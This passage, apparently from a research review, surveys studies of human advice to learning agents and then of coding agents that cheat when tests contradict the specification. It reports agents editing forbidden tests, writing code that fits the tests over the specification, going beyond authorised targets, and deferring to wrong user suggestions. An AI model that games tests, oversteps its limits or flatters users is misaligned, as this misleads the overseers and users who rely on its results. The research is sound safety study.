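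The same-board group nevertheless rated their display higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent (5.06, compared with 4.55 in the contrast group). They were partly right, because the familiar board does show what happened to those particular corrections. When an update had helped on that board, the same-board group recognised it 89.8 per cent of the time, compared with 77.7 per cent for the contrast group. But an advisor can see that the agent took up a correction without knowing whether the correction improved the agent.

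At the end, participants could play a round for a bonus themselves or let the agent play it. The contrast group handed the round to the agent most often, although only its lead over the random-board group was statistically significant. It was also the only group in which people who handed over the round had significantly better agents than people who did not.

The program needed the true scoring rule to pick the contrasting board, which is a serious restriction when the reward may be wrong. Two humanoid policies that differ only in posture can have equal returns, so a program that searches for the largest difference in return would never single out a scene that shows how they differ. It would have to search for the largest difference in behaviour instead.

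### Saying what the agent has learned or missed

A robot can also show an advisor samples of what it would do now. In *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024) had 26 people teach a simulated robot to reach goals on a grid. Everyone saw a percentage measuring the robot's performance. One group also watched five simulated runs after each set of demonstrations, with successes and failures in the same proportion as in a larger set of runs. The researchers report that this feedback improved the robot's performance, the efficiency of the teaching, and people's understanding of the robot, measured by asking them to predict its actions and destinations. The comparison is relevant to the humanoid because both groups saw the percentage, which is like a return.

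People can't always tell what a robot has missed by watching it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that learns to carry a coffee cup from demonstrations that pass a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care how close the cup gets to the laptop or was too busy keeping the cup level to control the distance. The method looks for features, such as distance from the laptop, that vary more than they would if the person had been controlling them, and the robot then names them.

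Twelve people guided a real robot arm by hand. They knew the mug had to stay upright, close to the table, and away from people and electronics, but the demonstrations the robot had already received neglected one of these goals. The robot asked for more demonstrations either without comment, after acting out what it had learned so far, or after naming the neglected goal. People who had watched it act often misidentified the neglected goal, while those who heard the goal named mostly reported concentrating on it.

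Only the demonstrations that followed an explanation of the gap improved the learned reward. The improvement was 0.021 on a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards, while the other two conditions lowered the result by 0.018 and 0.016. But much of this difference came from how the learning program weighted the demonstrations after an explanation, which was based on the assumption that people had attended to the named goal. Without this weighting, the result after an explanation also fell, by 0.017. When the program used the weighting in all three conditions, their results no longer differed significantly.

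In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the same three researchers, Merker, Walker and Bobu, replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons. Twelve people chose between pairs of simulated movements, ten pairs for each task. When the robot first named the feature it was unsure about, the learned reward improved significantly. People also found the choices easier, understood their purpose better and reported a lower workload, but they did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance them all. The simulations showed a related problem when the earlier demonstrations had neglected only one feature. The benefit of explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined, because answers about that feature did not show how to weigh it against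 the rest.

An agent can instead compare what it learned with what the advisor meant to teach. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, did this with a virtual robot that learns a puzzle from sets of three tokens. The teacher chooses the tokens and writes down what they are meant to show. A language model matches the sentence to the concepts the robot can learn, and a program computes

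mismatch = 1 − (concepts both intended and learned ÷ concepts learned)

In one of the paper's examples, a teacher wants to show different shapes and colours but picks two circles and a square in three colours. The robot learns only that colours must differ. The paper gives a mismatch of 0.5, but its formula gives 1 − 1/1 = 0 because it divides by the number of concepts learned. Dividing by the number intended gives 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. As printed, the formula does not count advice the robot missed whenever the robot learned something else the teacher intended.

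In a study with 150 people, feedback based on teachers' intentions led to significantly better results than feedback on the robot's performance or no feedback. It also reportedly improved people's understanding of how the robot learns and reduced their misconceptions. As with the humanoid's return, feedback on performance helped the advisor less than feedback on the advice.

In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) gave a learner a running estimate of what its teacher believed the learner knew. Teachers sorted cards into two bins by a rule, such as diamonds in one and ovals in the other. Many people keep showing cards that fit the rule and forget to eliminate alternatives, such as a rule about how the shapes are filled. When the learner detected this, it named the part of the rule that the teacher seemed to be teaching and an alternative that was still possible.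 Two comparison learners instead made a pair of statements about their own uncertainty, and one of these learners did so at random moments.

The researchers analysed data from 30 people, each of whom taught all three learners. After the learner's double statements, teachers chose significantly more informative cards than with either comparison learner. They also rated its feedback as more useful, at 3.62 compared with 3.14 for both others. Their confidence in what the learner knew did not differ significantly, and the sessions took about as long as with the others. A correction of this kind can therefore improve the next piece of advice.

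All these agents could name what was missing because their designers had supplied a suitable list of features, concepts or rules. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) identifies the harder requirement that an agent should recognise when it cannot represent what a person is trying to teach. For example, a humanoid with no feature for posture cannot report that it rejected advice about posture.

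## Language-model agents whose instructions conflict with their tests

A language model can process almost any written instruction, whereas a humanoid with no feature for posture cannot use advice about posture. Developers increasingly run language models as agents that edit files, run programs and check the results over many steps. A programmer might ask such an agent to fix a bug, after which automated tests run the program and compare its output with expected values.

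For these agents, the user's instruction is loosely analogous to advice, and the tests to the environment reward. The instruction usually states the real goal, while the tests check only some of its consequences, so the tests are closer to a proxy reward. In most of the experiments below, the agent also receives no reward and does not learn. Its developer trained it earlier, and it sees a failed test only as a message.

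### Tests that contradict the specification

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, built coding tasks in which an agent cannot both follow the written specification and pass the tests. They started from two public collections: LiveCodeBench, which contains self-contained programming puzzles, and SWE-bench, which contains real faults from large software projects. A language model then altered the tests in one of two ways:

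- A one-off change replaces one expected output with a wrong one. If a function should return 2 for some input, the test now expects 3.
- A conflicting change keeps the original check and adds another that expects a different output for the same input.

Agents could read and edit the tests, submit up to ten times, and see which tests had failed. Their instructions were not to modify the tests, and to stop if a test contradicted the specification. A correct program fails the one-off test, and no ordinary program can return both 2 and 3 for the same input. An agent can therefore pass only by editing the tests or by writing code that departs from the specification to satisfy them. The researchers call the share of tasks an agent passes its "cheating rate", which would ideally be zero.

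For SWE-bench, they checked that the altered tests rejected both the known correct repair and the unrepaired program, and dropped the tasks where either passed. This left 349 tasks of each kind. They did not run this check on the 103 LiveCodeBench tasks, which lack standard solutions.

GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 70 per cent, Claude Opus 4.1 on 54 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4 on 48 per cent and o3 on 39 per cent. On the versions with conflicting tests, GPT-5's rate was lower, at 54 per cent, while Opus 4.1's was 50 per cent and o3's was 49 per cent. Agents cheated far less on the puzzles, and GPT-5 passed only 2.9 per cent of the one-off versions. Agents cheated more often on the SWE-bench tasks whose original versions were easier, so difficulty doesn't explain the cheating.

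Passing an altered test shows that the agent set the specification aside, but not why. In one task, Opus 4.1 had to stop some database code from relying on outdated option names. The altered test required the outdated name to take priority, and the agent wrote code that did this, saying it was preserving backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding. The instructions told agents to put the specification first, but one set also advised them to look at the failing tests "to understand what behavior is expected". An agent that treats the tests as a more detailed statement of what the user wants is following part of those instructions.

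Editing the tests is clearer evidence because the instructions plainly forbade it. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder passed the conflicting SWE-bench tasks mainly this way, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of shortcuts.

A user who sees only that all the tests passed is in the same position as an advisor who sees only the humanoid's return. Reading the full record of the agent's work helps to detect cheating, but not reliably. Language models that read it recognised 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on the puzzles and 42 to 65 per cent on SWE-bench.

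### Wording and permission to stop

The researchers compared four versions of the instructions on the conflicting puzzles. The loosest told the agent to implement the specification and pass all the tests without modifying them. An agent cannot do all of this on an impossible task, so a pass under this version is weak evidence of disobedience. The next version removed the requirement to pass the tests, but GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85 per cent of the time. Under the strictest version, which told the agent to stop and explain what was wrong with the tests, GPT-5's rate fell to 1 per cent and o3's fell to 33 per cent.

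The models and tests stayed the same, so the wording must have caused the difference. The wording mattered less on SWE-bench, where switching from strict to loose instructions raised GPT-5's rate from 54 to 66 per cent and Opus 4.1's from 50 to 55.

Even under the strict instructions, agents had no real way to stop, because the run continued and they kept receiving reports of failed tests. Zhong and colleagues therefore let agents end a run by submitting a phrase that asked for human help. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, but had much less effect on Opus 4.1. Ending a run early also leaves fewer chances to cheat. That probably explains only a small part of the fall, because allowing several submissions instead of one had raised the average cheating rate across models only from 33 to 38 per cent. The designers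 had to add the option of asking for help, whereas the earlier decision threshold already included asking a question among the agent's options.

Restricting access to the tests also helps. Hiding them reduced cheating almost to zero but made agents worse at the ordinary tasks. Making them read-only preserved performance on those tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests, though agents could still write code that fitted the tests rather than the specification.

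These results all come from 2025 models. For 2026 models, the available figures are from developers' own tests, which differ from ImpossibleBench and from each other. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's results on impossible coding problems, gives a reward-hacking rate of 45.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, or 37.5 per cent with a prompt discouraging it. The rates for Claude Mythos Preview are 37.5 per cent without the prompt and 20.0 per cent with it. OpenAI built a test after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time when faced with a difficult or impossible task, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A model that stays within its target may still write code to suit a wrong test, so this result doesn't show how Astra would do on ImpossibleBench.

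Rates in everyday use look much lower. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model tried to get round restrictions or gain improper access in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses within the company. It did so to finish the user's task, not to pursue an independent goal. But this figure is a share of all monitored responses, and most requests presumably involve no conflict between the task and a restriction.

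### One model, three time horizons

How capable a model appears can depend on whether evaluators judge it by whether it followed the instruction or by its score. METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It solves three properly, fails three, and passes four by breaking the rules. Its success rate is 30 per cent if the evaluators count those four as failures, 70 per cent if they count them as successes, and 50 per cent if they discard them. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50 per cent, so this choice can change it substantially.

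METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent set-up. METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting faults in the evaluation or using strategies that the task disallows.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
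| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the task as set, but underestimates its ability if it could have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success gives the model credit for solutions it never produced. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks.

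The cheating rate is not a fixed property of the model either. METR believes that the set-up's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence it, as they did in ImpossibleBench. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.)

### Training that rewards the shortcut

Researchers have to control the training to find out how such habits form. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) did this with small open models and an arithmetic game. The model has to reach a target number using each of the numbers it is given exactly once. It receives one file for its answer and another with the test, and it can change both. Training rewards it for passing the test. The researchers separately check whether the answer is correct and never show the model the result.

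The researchers first trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone. Two learned to pass the test without solving the problem, while the others got better at the game. The researchers then had models imitate about 15,600 worked examples by a stronger model, o4-mini, before reinforcement learning. They had kept only examples that passed the test, but o4-mini had cheated in 1.2 per cent of these, which was enough to change the outcome for several models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had not cheated after reinforcement learning alone, but when imitation came first it cheated on 96 per cent of problems. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated after the same training.

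The cheating carried over to HumanEval, another set of programming tasks. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share flagged as cheating rose from 3 per cent before training to 38 per cent afterwards. A language model flagged the solutions, and its agreement with human judges was moderate to substantial.

The researchers also tried forbidding the model to change the tests while still rewarding it for doing so. Cheating fell below 20 per cent, but the share of problems the model solved correctly also fell, to about 40 per cent with the milder wording and to zero with the stricter one. Another approach was to tell the model to use the shortcut during training and remove that instruction afterwards. This nearly eliminated cheating in later use, perhaps because the model had learned to take the shortcut only when asked.

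Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted a penalty p whenever the model passed the test without solving the problem, so that

- a correct solution earns 1
- a shortcut earns 1 − p
- a failed test earns 0

If the model solves a problem honestly with probability q, an honest attempt earns an average reward of q. Assuming the shortcut always passes, an honest attempt earns more only when q is above 1 − p, where p is the penalty. With no penalty, the shortcut earns more unless the model is certain to solve the problem. The success rate needed is above 75 per cent with a penalty of 0.25, but only above 25 per cent with a penalty of 0.75. This fits the finding that larger penalties worked better, since a model early in training solves few problems.

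Removing the cheating examples before the imitation stage worked best. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model eventually solved about 78 per cent of problems.

This experiment supports firmer conclusions about causes than ImpossibleBench, because the researchers changed one part of the training at a time. When they held the number of examples at 2,000 and varied only the share that showed cheating, models given 10 or 20 per cent began cheating earlier than those given 5 per cent. But the models were small and the tasks took a single step. The results show one way training can lead a model to cheat, and GPT-5 may have learned to cheat in a different way.

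### Following a user who is wrong

Agents can also make the opposite error and follow a user's mistaken advice. In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this by adding a plausible but wrong suggestion to tasks from six existing collections. For example, the user might write "I think the issue is in…" and name the wrong part of a program. The real task and its scoring stayed the same. Like the courier's advisor who fears a safe bridge, the user has a sound goal but gives advice based on a false belief about how to reach it.

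The table shows each model's score, out of 100, before and after the researchers added the suggestion.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | 89.2 → 79.2 | 89.1 → 68.8 | 91.4 → 67.2 | 85.6 → 53.8 | 88.8 → 65.8 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 90.0 → 75.5 | 80.5 → 64.0 | 79.8 → 71.4 | 78.0 → 70.8 | 77.2 → 68.8 |
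| Harder software repair (SWE-bench Pro) | 71.0 → 59.5 | 57.5 → 48.0 | 61.5 → 63.0 | 53.8 → 42.8 | 53.8 → 37.2 |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 67.9 → 61.7 | 76.5 → 58.0 | 67.4 → 53.9 | 68.5 → 44.9 | 67.4 → 36.0 |
| Expert exam questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 45.5 → 41.6 | 45.4 → 38.2 | 51.8 → 48.5 | 43.6 → 38.5 | 46.8 → 41.5 |
| Use of online tools (MCP-Atlas) | 80.0 → 75.2 | 77.8 → 61.8 | 66.9 → 55.0 | 83.0 → 68.1 | 79.6 → 58.8 |

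Scores fell in 29 of the 30 comparisons. In the worst case, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost almost half its score on command-line work. The advice was always wrong, and for most tasks a program with access to the correct answer wrote it. The results therefore do not measure how much agents lose with ordinary users, whose suggestions are often right.

To check what caused the loss, the researchers told the agent exactly which suggestion was misleading. In customer service, this reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's relative loss from 25.9 per cent to 0.6 per cent, so the suggestion had caused nearly all of it. A general warning that users may propose the wrong solution reduced the loss only to 15.0 per cent, and it made no difference to this model on SWE-bench Verified.

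Being able to run tests gives agents some protection against misleading suggestions. Even when the researchers ordered them to follow the misleading suggestion every time, agents still solved between 50 and 61 per cent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, because running the tests revealed the mistake. The same kind of tests misled agents in ImpossibleBench, so an agent that always trusted tests over users would do badly there, though it would do well in this experiment.

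In customer-service conversations, the three Gemini models identified the flaw in the customer's suggestion or the relevant company rule in their written reasoning 92 per cent of the time on average. In 23 to 34 per cent of those conversations, depending on the model, the agent never mentioned it to the customer. When the simulated customer kept insisting until the agent explained why the suggestion was unhelpful, Gemini 3.1 Pro's relative loss on airline requests rose from 47.6 to 52.4 per cent. Telling the agent to expect such insistence and defend its reasoning cut the loss to 28.6 per cent.

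### How much weight a user's opinion gets

Simpler experiments with factual questions show that models' trust depends little on the user's claimed expertise. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), users stated a wrong opinion without any argument, and models agreed with it 63.7 per cent of the time on average. Whether users called themselves beginners or advanced changed a model's rate by at most 4.4 per cent. If such claims carry any information, a sensible trust weight would vary more than this, although a model shouldn't simply defer to a claim of expertise, because it may be false.

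Deferring to users can also help. *Check My Work?* (2025) simulated students who mentioned an answer when asking for help. The largest effects were in GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, whose accuracy rose by 14.7 per cent when the student's answer was right and fell by 15 per cent when it was wrong. If students are right with probability p, the average effect is

14.7 × p − 15 × (1 − p)

which is positive when p is above about 50.5 per cent. This model would therefore gain from students who are right slightly more often than not, and lose from the rest. The larger versions were less affected in both directions.

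*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that how often models change their answers is not a pure measure of deference. A model changes its answer only if the user's influence outweighs how firmly it held that answer. Suppose two models give a user's claim the same weight, enough to multiply the odds of the wrong answer by ten. If the first model favoured the right answer by 20 to 1, it still favours it by 2 to 1 and keeps its answer. If the second favoured the right answer by 5 to 1, it now favours the wrong one by 2 to 1 and changes its answer.

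It is difficult to say which stage of training causes sycophancy. Wu and colleagues attribute it to the later stages, where human approval rewards agreement. *Locating Sycophancy* cites conflicting evidence. One early study found that models already agreed with users before this training, and that the training neither added to the tendency nor removed it. When one of the study's tests was repeated on OpenAI's models, they clearly agreed with users only after they had been trained to follow instructions.

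Telling a model to resist wrong opinions does not always work. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), this instruction did not make DeepSeek or Doubao more accurate when users stated false beliefs. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, Qwen changed 56.1 per cent of its initially uncertain answers to the user's wrong answer.
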